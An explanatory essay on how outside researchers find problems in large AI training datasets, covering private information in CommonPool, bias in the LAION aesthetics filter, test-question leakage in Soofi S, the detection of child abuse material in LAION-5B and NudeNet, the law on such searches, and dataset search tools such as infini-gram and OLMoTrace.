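*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of DataComp's datasets for personal information. The audit found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. Other researchers had already examined how DataComp filtered its data, but they focused mostly on sexual content, toxicity and bias. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote the paper, people had downloaded the datasets more than 2.2 million times,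 including half a million times in October 2024.

The researchers searched only the smallest official version of the dataset, a random selection of 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion samples, which they downloaded in April 2025. To count résumés, they first used software to read any text in the pictures and pick out those with words such as "resume" or "cover letter". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. People then went through the pictures and kept 805 that were legible and did not look fake. The team searched for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

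Because the sample was a thousandth of the whole, the estimate for the full dataset is 168 × 1,000, or 168,000. Another random sample would have given a slightly different count. Counts of this kind typically vary by about their own square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues made several estimates at once, which calls for a wider margin than usual, and their range corresponds to about two and a half times that figure:

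168 ± 2.5 × 13 ≈ 136 to 200, or 136,000 to 200,000 in the full dataset

The headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the low end of this range. It is also conservative because it leaves out résumés that the keywords missed and people with no public profile.

To look for missed faces, the team ran a second program, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 pictures where SCRFD had detected none. The team checked these by hand and found that 854 showed real people, 357 were drawings and 234 were mistakes. Scaling the 854 up to all 12.8 billion pictures gives about 109 million, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces cover fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to identify, but some were large and clear, and 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name.

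The failure of the blurring was predictable. CommonPool's makers had tested the face detector, SCRFD, before release and found that it caught about 90.5% of faces. In a dataset this size, even a good detector misses tens of millions of faces. The outsiders supplied the number of missed faces and proved that they included those of identifiable people.

An estimate like this establishes that a problem exists, but it does not say where most of it is. Hong and colleagues can point to 168 résumés. The other 136,000 or so are somewhere among samples that they did not download, and nobody can delete a picture that nobody has located. Sampling can also miss rare problems altogether. If a dataset contains *k* bad items and an auditor examines a random fraction *f* of it, the chance of seeing none of them is

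P(none) = (1 − *f*)^*k* ≈ e^(−*fk*)

An auditor who samples one in every thousand items has about a 90% chance of missing all of 100 bad items and a 37% chance of missing all of 1,000. Sampling works well for finding résumés because there are so many of them.

The delay also reduced what auditors could examine. Every image address worked when CommonPool's makers built the dataset in 2023, but 21.4% of those sampled failed two years later. Early users may have copies of pictures that an auditor starting today could not download.

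### Bias from a filter

Auditors can search a dataset for bad pictures or captions, but not for items that a filter wrongly removed, and each item that remains may be harmless. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited one such filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores pictures from 1 to 10 for how much people would like them. LAION used it to select 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5, and a subset of about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. The earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from the larger selection.

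LAION had published the score and caption of every selected picture, so Taylor and colleagues could compare the top subset with the rest. For each of a list of words about identity, they calculated a standard measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log (share of top-subset captions with the word ÷ share of all captions with the word)

A positive value means that the word is more common in the top subset than expected by chance. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value on the list. Words for men, gay people, Jews and Muslims were less common than expected. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions are an imperfect guide to pictures, because people rarely mention that someone in a photograph is white.

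The team then used the predictor to score two art collections. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art reached 6.5, and nearly all of these were oil paintings, watercolours, photographs or Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second collection, of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

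Taylor and colleagues see in this an "imperial gaze" that ranks art by white Western taste. The museum figures only partly support that reading. Greek and Roman art, with 30,011 images, also had none above 6.5, and European sculpture and decorative arts had one among 37,709. The predictor seems to give high scores to flat, realistic pictures and low scores to photographs of objects from any continent. A museum's African collection would score low for that reason alone, because it is mostly objects. Separating the two explanations would require comparing paintings with paintings.

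The evidence about where the scores came from is stronger. About 60% of the pictures used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them. Most of the others were AI-generated images rated by volunteers, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. The rest were logos rated by 18 people. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said in a video that he decided how to combine the three sources largely by looking at the results.

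The logo set was hard to find. LAION's announcement didn't link to it, and web searches turned up only passing mentions. Taylor and colleagues eventually found a link in LAION's chat server to an unlisted video in which Schuhmann says where the data is. They call the set "de facto private", although anyone with the address could download it. In 2022, Schuhmann had invited others to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

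### Test questions in a German model

The quickest discovery concerned Soofi S, a language model for German and English. A publicly funded German consortium presented it in 2026 as "sovereign", meaning built under German and European control. The consortium published nearly all of the model's training data or said where to get it. One small part, QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 standard tests. Many tests have separate practice and exam questions, and training on the practice questions is acceptable.

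In July 2026 Elie Bakouch, an outside researcher, noticed that QA-base also contained lightly rephrased questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that developers use to compare models. A revised version of the model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirms the finding and credits "community members".

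GPQA has no practice questions. Its creators published the whole exam as one file, which the hosting site labels "train" by default. The consortium's software collected files with that label, so it included the exam. Droste and colleagues write that checking the file's contents was their responsibility.

They had also watched the model's GPQA score during training and seen nothing odd. It rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included the leaked questions. Over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on a programming test and 9 on a general science test, so a rise of 11 looked normal. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of that phase's data. Outsiders spotted the leak shortly after release by reading the questions, after insiders had missed it despite having the data for months.

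A written description of the data would not have exposed the leak, because the consortium believed that QA-base held only practice questions. The consortium's new safeguards include checking each source against its original publication and searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the tests. Checking the source would have prevented this leak, but the search might not have, since these questions had been rephrased and some translated into German.

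### Short lags and long ones

The table lists these cases and two discoveries of child abuse material in order of lag. An asterisk marks a commonly cited date that does not come from the audits described in detail above.

| Dataset | Released | First documented finding | Lag | Finder | Method | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-base (Soofi S) | 2026 | July 2026 | Weeks at most | Elie Bakouch and others | Reading the questions | Leaked test questions |
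| LAION-400M, images | August 2021* | October 2021 | 2 months | Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe | Searching and viewing images | Pornography, stereotypes |
| ChestX-ray14 | 2017* | 2017* | A few months | Luke Oakden-Rayner | Expert reading of X-rays | Wrong labels |
| LAION-2B-en, captions | 2022 | 2023 | About 1 year | Birhane and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier | Hateful text |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | December 2023 | 1 to 2 years | David Thiel | Mainly hash matching | CSAM |
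| C4 | 2019* | 2021* | About 2 years | Dodge and colleagues | Analysis of words and web addresses | Biased filter, leaked tests |
| LAION-400M, captions | August 2021* | 2023 | About 2 years | Birhane and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier | Hateful text |
| CommonPool | April 2023 | 2025 | About 2 years | Hong and colleagues | Random sample, checked by hand | Private information |
| Books3 | 2020* | 2023* | About 3 years | Alex Reisner | Extracting book numbers | Named authors' pirated books |
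| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016* | 2019* | About 3 years | Adam Harvey | Checking who was included | Faces used without consent |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 2022 | 2026 | About 4 years | Taylor and colleagues | Comparing scores | Biased filter |
| NudeNet | 2019* | 2025* | About 6 years | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Hash matching | CSAM |
| ImageNet, person categories | 2009* | 2019* | About 10 years | Crawford and Paglen | Reading labels | Insulting labels |
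| 80 Million Tiny Images | 2008* | 2020* | About 12 years | Prabhu and Birhane | Reading labels | Slurs as labels |

Size explains little. LAION-400M has about five times as many pictures as Tiny Images, and outsiders found serious problems in it within two months.

A better explanation is that outsiders find a problem sooner when it is easy to recognise. The three quickest cases fit this explanation. Anyone can compare a suspicious question with a published exam, pornography is obvious to whoever sees it, and a radiologist can tell that an X-ray doesn't match its label. The aesthetics filter also fits, because its bias took longer to find and shows up only in statistics. But the two slowest cases contradict the explanation, since slurs in a list of labels are very easy to recognise.

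In those two cases, nobody was asking the question. The two entries for LAION-400M show the same thing within a single dataset. Captions are far easier to download and search than pictures, yet the audit of the captions came about two years later, because somebody first had to think the text was worth checking. In each of the quick cases, someone with a ready-made test had a reason to apply it to a new release. Birhane and Prabhu had published their criticism of Tiny Images the year before LAION-400M appeared, and people have a reason to check the scores of a model presented as the strongest of its kind.

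If that is right, the time it takes to find problems depends on a small number of people. There is some sign of this in the table, where Birhane and Prabhu account for four of the 14 rows and William Agnew worked on both the CommonPool and the aesthetics audits. Reports of software flaws also come disproportionately from a few people, but 14 well-known cases are too few for a real comparison.

The longest lags in the table all belong to old datasets. This is probably partly because outsiders have become faster, since hardly anyone audited datasets in 2010. But it is also because problems that take a long time to find in newer datasets haven't been found yet, so a dataset released in 2022 cannot have a lag of ten years. A fair comparison would fix a period, such as the first three years after release, and measure what share of the datasets from each year had a documented finding by then.

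### The missing denominator

That comparison would also need the datasets in which nobody found problems, and the table has none. Auditors have probably examined some of these carefully and found little, but far more have never had an audit. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of datasets, while the audits that Hong and colleagues cite repeatedly cover a few famous ones, such as C4, LAION and DataComp.

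Even for a dataset that somebody has audited, a discovery rate requires the number of problems the audit missed. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their solution could work for data. Two teams search the same dataset independently for the same kind of problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first finds 40 bad items and the second finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of everything, the total is about 100:

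total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 items, so about 42 remain. The method assumes that a team is no more likely to find an item the other team found than one it missed. This assumption fails when auditors use the same keywords and classifiers, because they find the same easy items. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimated total comes out too low.

Soofi S provides a small direct count of the problems that outsiders found and missed. After the outsiders reported GPQA, the consortium rechecked every source in QA-base and found that the same mistake had let in three more tests: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. All four were in the published files, but by the report's account, outsiders had identified only GPQA. They had only had a short time, and they had focused on the test that appeared in the model's published results, where a leak would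 matter most. A single dataset is far too little to generalise from.

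## How was child abuse material in public image datasets found?

Two of the discoveries in the table were of child sexual abuse material, in LAION-5B and NudeNet. Both datasets were publicly downloadable, but very few people could lawfully check them for such material. Both discoveries depended on a few organisations that hold fingerprints of known abuse images, and on someone bringing the dataset to their attention.

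### Suspicions about LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses and captions. Its makers at LAION knew before its release that it could link to illegal pictures. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how the organisation dealt with them. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that the team had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

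In August 2022, somebody reported to Hugging Face an entry in LAION-5B whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway because of the caption. Meanwhile, the AI researcher Alex Champandard had come across the same entry himself. *Legal Issue*, a complaint on the dataset's Hugging Face page that appears to be his, lists the organizations he told: the FBI, Interpol, a charity funded by the US Department of Justice, and Hugging Face, by email and through an employee on Twitter.

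Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied to Champandard's public posts that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and that "none has been found." Even if that was true, it was weak evidence that the dataset was clean, because people without fingerprints of known images could only guess from the captions. They could not lawfully open the pictures to check.

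Champandard also tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the harms of online technology. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outside party had alerted his group to suspicious content and had been unable to get anyone to act. He said the group checked the examples against a database of known abuse images and found no matches. Thiel and his colleagues still worked out how to search the dataset properly, and they began in about September 2023.

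### How the search worked

The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns a picture into a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashing, which Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* defines as giving similar hashes to pictures that look similar. A resized copy of a known picture should therefore still match. Cryptographic hashes, the other common type, match only if two files are identical.

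Thiel's group sent PhotoDNA the web addresses, and the service fetched the pictures. Nobody at Stanford downloaded or saw them. But the service accepted only about five addresses a second by default, and at that rate the whole dataset would have taken

5,850,000,000 ÷ 5 = 1.17 billion seconds, or about 37 years

The group therefore had to choose where to look. LAION had used its own classifier to estimate how likely each picture was to be unsafe for work, and had published the scores. Thiel's group began with the highest-scoring entries. He later said that most of the CSAM they found had a score above 90%. That is partly because they looked there first, so it doesn't show that the low-scoring entries were free of it.

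The group passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that can lawfully view such pictures. Its staff checked that each match was abuse material. This mattered for the final count and for the next step, in which the group used confirmed matches to find more. A harmless picture among them would have misdirected the search.

For that step the group used embeddings, the lists of numbers an image model uses to represent what a picture shows. Pictures of similar things have similar numbers. The dataset included an embedding for each picture, so the group looked up the pictures with embeddings closest to each match's and sent those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one part of the dataset. An initial 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates. Of the 1,954 still online, 88 matched, or about one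 in 22. These were copies of 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. Repetition makes the harm worse because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears often in its training data.

PhotoDNA recognises only pictures that somebody has already identified. To look for others, the group ran a classifier built by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in a temporary cloud environment, and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring pictures to the Canadian centre. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, also supplied a list of cryptographic hashes. LAION's files included exact hashes of the pictures, so the group could compare the two lists. That comparison misses even slightly altered copies, but it works even when the picture has gone offline.

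Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on December 20, 2023, less than four months after the work began. According to 404 Media, the group had found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. The remaining 2,218 were not necessarily mistakes, because the Canadian centre confirmed matches "where possible", according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

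The suspected instances amount to about one in every 1.8 million entries. A random sample of 12.8 million entries, the size that auditors used to find résumés in CommonPool, would contain about seven on average, so searching one would have missed nearly all of them.

The true number was certainly higher. The report called its total a "significant undercount", according to IT World Canada. The hash lists were incomplete, LAION's safety classifier made mistakes, and the group had no copy of the pictures as they were when LAION collected them. About 30% of the addresses it checked were already dead. If the dead links had been as likely to lead to abuse images as the live ones, the total for the pictures the group fetched would rise by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, which would raise the total further. He put the likely shortfall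 from dead links at 30 to 50%, but his "gut feeling" was that the real total was two to five times what the group had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset just before the report came out and released a cleaned version in 2024, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) describes.

### Why the problem stayed "in limbo"

Between the first complaint and Thiel's report, people who worked with the dataset had suspicions that nobody confirmed or ruled out. Thiel told Hendrix that the evidence was all anecdotal and that nobody had measured anything. Some people said they had seen inappropriate things, and others pointed to worrying captions.

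He blamed this largely on the law, which does not allow people to search for such material. Hash matching avoids much of that problem, since the person searching never has to possess or view a picture, but few people can use it. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that the organisations that maintain the hash databases share them only under contract. They have good reason to be careful, because somebody with unrestricted access could keep altering an abuse image until it no longer matched. But the restriction also keeps out a graduate student who wants to check a dataset before using it.

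The Stanford group already had access to PhotoDNA because it routinely scanned the social media posts it collected for other research. The discovery therefore looks rather accidental. If Champandard had taken his suspicions to a university department without PhotoDNA, its staff could have done little more than he had.

Computing power was less of an obstacle than the 37-year figure suggests, because large-scale matching is practical for an organisation that has the hashes. British police keep a database of millions of known abuse files, and a border officer can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Thiel thought that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION instead relied on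 CLIP and a set of keywords, some of which he thought made little sense. A model like CLIP learns what things look like, so it is poorly suited to judging whether someone is legally under age.

Thiel said his group could do the analysis only because LAION had been transparent about its data. The group used LAION's safety scores, embeddings and hashes as well as its web addresses, and a list of addresses alone would have been far harder to search. In the LAION-5B case, openness allowed an outsider to raise the suspicion and a specialist to confirm it, but it did not give the dataset's many other users a way to do the same.

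### NudeNet

NudeNet is much smaller than LAION-5B, with more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting services and adult websites. Developers use it to train and test software that detects nudity, often so that websites can block it. Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contains the pictures themselves. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered it since June 2019.

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found nearly 680 pictures in NudeNet that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims the authorities had identified or already knew about, according to the announcement, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The centre combined image matching with manual review and did not search for material that was new to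 it, so the total is a minimum.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier. Researchers who used the classifier may never have had the pictures on their computers, so 250 is a poor estimate of how many teams could have noticed the abuse material. If the 50 were typical, about 65 of the 250 works used the pictures, but the centre does not say how it chose the 50.

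Roughly one NudeNet picture in 1,000 was a problem, more than a thousand times the rate in LAION-5B. At that rate, even 65 teams is a lot of potential viewers. Someone who viewed 1,000 NudeNet pictures at random would have had about a 60% chance of seeing at least one that the centre later flagged. Some users probably did see one, but a stranger often cannot tell a 17-year-old from an adult, whereas the centre could match a picture to a known victim. Many users must also have run a program on the whole collection without looking at any of the pictures.

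Mark Russo, an independent app developer, raised the alarm, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (2025). Russo was building an app that detects nudity on a user's own device, so that private pictures never leave it. To measure how well it worked, he downloaded NudeNet and unzipped it into his Google Drive. Shortly afterwards, Google suspended his account, telling him it contained content involving the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child.

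On July 31, 2025, Russo lost an email account he had used for 14 years, along with the Google services that ran his apps and paid him for their advertising. He appealed the same day, saying the pictures came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google upheld the suspension and later rejected a second appeal. Russo also reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian centre, which investigated and sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, and the site took the dataset down. Google restored his account months later, only after a 404 Media reporter asked about it, and conceded that its review should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious".

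### What the scan did that users had not

Google's scanner flagged the material soon after Russo uploaded it, but no user is known to have reported it in the six years it was publicly available. This lends some support to the view that automatic scanning works and open release does not. NudeNet is small enough that PhotoDNA, at the five pictures a second that Thiel described, could have checked all of it in about 39 hours. Nobody with the means to run this easy check had done so. The case seems to show that known images are fairly easy to identify in large datasets, although 404 Media took it as a sign of how hard it is to identify harmful images in them.

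The comparison is imperfect, however. The scan took moments, but it could not begin until somebody uploaded the pictures to a service that scans. Nobody knows how many earlier users stored NudeNet on Google Drive or a similar service. If a scanner flagged any of them, they may have deleted the files or lost their accounts without telling anyone where the pictures came from. A scan in 2019 also might not have caught the same images, because a scanner can match only the hashes on its list that day, and child-safety organisations keep adding new ones. Thiel suspected that this was one reason why known abuse images were still on large, well-run websites for LAION to collect. Those sites check pictures when users upload them but don't necessarily recheck old ones.

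Google's scan led it to suspend Russo's account, but not to act against NudeNet. In his first appeal, Russo told Google where the pictures had come from, and Google still upheld the suspension. Of the four steps from release to repair, the scanner did the looking and some of the recognising, and Russo did the reporting. The Canadian centre confirmed the finding and got Academic Torrents to act. If Russo had given up on his account, the dataset might still be available.

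Scanners also make mistakes, so a person has to confirm what they find. SiliconANGLE (2022), citing the New York Times, reported that Google banned a father after his family photographed his sick son for a doctor. Google says it uses trained specialists as well as automated technology to identify CSAM, but it treated the user as an offender in both that case and Russo's.

The scan did not depend on open release either, since a company that ran it on a closed dataset would have found the same known images. Release did help by making NudeNet available to someone with no connection to its maker, who had every reason to report the abuse images once he knew about them, and by letting the Canadian centre examine the whole collection. It also let anyone who wanted the abuse images download them for six years.

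### The law on looking

The main US federal statute on CSAM applies to people who knowingly possess it, or knowingly access it in order to view it. 404 Media's account of the LAION case therefore goes too far when it says that viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime even if it happens by accident. But an auditor who downloads a dataset to look for abuse images can hardly say that finding them was accidental, and the statute has no general exception for research. The law is less clear on lists of links, which are all that LAION distributed. Online services must report apparent CSAM that they become aware of, but they have no general duty to search for it.

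American researchers have found ways to work within these limits. Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist, told 404 Media that he sends some of his work to colleagues in Canada, where the law has exceptions for research. Local police have deputised Marcus Rogers and Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar of Purdue University, so they can view the material themselves in a secure police facility with surveillance cameras and its own network. Seigfried-Spellar, who studies how to identify people from their hands, still avoids gathering pictures from adult forums because she cannot verify the age of everyone in them.

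Britain makes an exception for the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets abuse images removed from the web. An agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service lets it search for, download and hold them. Other people who want to test AI systems have had no such protection. In November 2025 the UK government proposed to change that in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). According to the announcement, developers could not test whether a model would produce abuse images because producing one was a crime even in a test. The proposal would let ministers authorise AI companies and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run these tests.

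The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of indecent photographs of children. The power came into force on June 29, 2026, but testers have no protection under it until ministers make the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and authorise each tester. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) argues that the details should be left to regulations because AI changes quickly and testers may need new authorisations at short notice.

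The section does not mention datasets, and it probably does not cover an audit like Thiel's. It protects activities carried out in, or in connection with, testing "technology" to find out whether somebody made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create such material. An auditor of LAION-5B instead checks whether the dataset already contains abuse images. The case for the change in the House of Lords was also about models. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the argument that the defence would help a company "understand the capabilities of its models".

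The section might still cover data in two ways. First, if investigators suspect that somebody has adapted a model to produce abuse images, examining its training images could count as something done "in connection with" testing the model. Second, the Act makes it an offence to make or possess a child sexual abuse image-generator, and says that a "thing" that can be such a generator includes "information in electronic form". That wording is broad enough to include a dataset compiled specifically to train such a model, and the testing defence can extend to this offence, although the offence had not yet come into force in the August 2026 text of the Act. Neither argument would help someone who wants to check an ordinary collection of web images that might contain a few illegal ones.

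Ministers probably cannot close this gap through regulations, because the Act lets them change the list of offences the defence covers but not the definition of testing. Unless Parliament amends the Act, an outsider in Britain who suspects that a dataset contains abuse material will have to work much as Thiel did, relying on a service to fetch and fingerprint the pictures and on an organisation with permission to look at the matches.

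## What tools let outsiders search data of this size?

Someone who opens files at random will almost never come across a rare problem in a dataset with billions of items. Suppose that a share *p* of the items is bad and that an auditor looks at *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of these is bad is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance reaches 95% when (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05. For small *p*, that happens at about *n* = 3/*p*, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05.

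404 Media reported 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, or one in about 1.8 million of its 5.85 billion entries. An auditor would have to view about 5.4 million random pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take 63 days at one picture a second without a pause. The true share was probably higher, but even if there were five times as many, which is Thiel's highest guess, the search would take nearly two weeks.

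A targeted search does far better. When Thiel's group checked the pictures most similar to its first matches, about one in 22 of those still online also matched. At that rate, an auditor would need to check about 65 pictures instead of 5.4 million. The original lead was a caption that made Champandard suspicious. It was in Spanish, according to the AI Incident Database, so a search for English words would have missed it.

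Most tools for searching large datasets give an auditor a small set of items that are much more likely than average to be bad. But the auditor has to know something about the problem in advance, such as its exact wording or what it looks like.

### Exact phrases

A program that read a whole dataset from start to finish for every query would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, does the slow work once, before anyone searches. It lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. For the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

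1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Both places where "the" occurs are now next to each other. To find a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes before or after that point alphabetically, discards the half that can't contain it and repeats. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion positions this way takes only about 42 steps. Computer scientists call this kind of list a suffix array.

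In June 2026, the documentation for infini-gram's public service, *API Endpoint*, listed the full training data of several OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, along with Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4. Most searches take a few hundredths of a second. Searches for two phrases together are less reliable. By default, the phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads). If one phrase occurs more than 50,000 times, infini-gram checks only a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. The documentation warns that a search for "birds" and "oil" together might therefore return zero. An auditor who gets a false zero like that could easily conclude that the data doesn't contain the problem they searched for.

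A suffix array also takes up several times as much space as the text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes less than half the space of the text. It stores the text in a reversible order that compresses well. It also keeps only one in 32 of the sorted positions and works out the others when a search needs them. Searches take seconds, but indexing takes far fewer resources. One machine with 128 virtual processors could index 46 terabytes of text in 50 days. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days.

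That is a lot of computing for one person but not for a university or a company. By July 2026, the service covered seven Common Crawl releases from 2025, and anyone could download the finished indexes, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. Other groups have started to build their own indexes. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* uses the same software to search 1.36 billion news articles.

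Xu and colleagues used their index to look for leaked test questions. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and calculated

η = pieces found in the dataset ÷ all pieces

They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%. For example, a question with 40 pieces, 34 of which occur somewhere in the dataset, has an η of 85% and is dirty. They found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a popular 17-terabyte training dataset. For SQuAD, a reading test, 40.1% of the passages were dirty. In 82.6% of the dirty cases in DCLM-baseline, the question and its correct answer appeared together exactly as in the test, and only about 1% were false alarms.

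The index also showed questions from GPQA, the science test that later leaked into Soofi S's training data, starting to appear in web crawls. None of the test's 448 questions was dirty in DCLM-baseline, whose pages date from 2022 or earlier, but four were dirty in the January 2025 Common Crawl release and nine in the February release.

But this method would probably have missed the rephrased questions in Soofi S's data, because even a difference in capitalization prevents a match. So a low η is only weak evidence that a question hasn't leaked, though a high η is good evidence that it has.

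### Starting from a model's answer

An outsider who has no particular phrase in mind can start with something a model has written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built on infini-gram, that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the model's training data. Most of these are common phrases such as "at the end of the day", so the tool multiplies the relative frequencies of the words in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For an answer of average length, about 460 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

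OLMoTrace lets a user who gets a suspicious answer check whether the same words were in the training data. In one example, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and a line of its arithmetic appeared in the data from the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of an answer, so the match doesn't prove that the model copied the line. Users also can't use OLMoTrace to find bad data that the model never repeats, which is probably most of the bad data.

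Small changes in wording can make it harder for OLMoTrace to find a text's source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method, on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke a long match into short fragments that many other programs also contained.

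### Counting

Some problems can be found only by counting. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools that scan an entire dataset and report, among other things, which websites the text came from, which phrases are most common, how many documents are duplicates, and how much of the text looks toxic or contains personal information.

A list of the most common phrases is probably the closest thing to a useful way of browsing, because it can reveal problems nobody was looking for. It would show a cookie notice that a scraping error had copied into a million documents, but not a single leaked medical letter. The counts of toxic text and personal information are only as accurate as the programs that detect them, as with the hate-speech detector that Birhane and colleagues ran on LAION's captions. Most individuals also lack the necessary computing power. The researchers used a machine with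 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a separate cluster for searching.

### Pictures

LAION-5B was public from the start, but it is a list of URLs. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that nobody can see the pictures in such a dataset without following the links.

Search engines for these datasets use embeddings, the lists of numbers that Thiel's group used to find similar abuse images. A model such as CLIP gives similar embeddings to a picture and a phrase that describes it, so a user can type some words or upload a picture and get back the entries with the closest embeddings. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) describes an index of this kind for all of LAION-5B, which LAION released in January 2023 with a public search page. The software is called clip-retrieval.

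Such a search is good at finding pictures that resemble one the user already has, but much worse at showing that something is absent. It returns the closest entries even if none is close, and the user has to decide where the real matches stop. It also doesn't give a count, so the audit of CommonPool needed a random sample to estimate how many résumés the dataset contained.

Spawning, a company that helps artists keep their work out of training data, built a simpler site called Have I Been Trained. Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out* describes three ways to search it: by picture, by descriptive words and by web domain. A photographer could use the domain search to see every picture in a dataset that came from her website. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* includes the example of a woman who found a photo from her medical records,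 a picture that hardly anyone else could have recognised as private.

Other lookup tools cover narrower subjects. Exposing.ai lets people check whether their Flickr photos are in datasets for face recognition. According to its *FAQ*, it searches only for exact matches with a Flickr username or photo number, so it cannot help somebody who appears in a stranger's photo. The Atlantic magazine released a tool in June 2026 that lets musicians search training data for their songs, according to Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data*.

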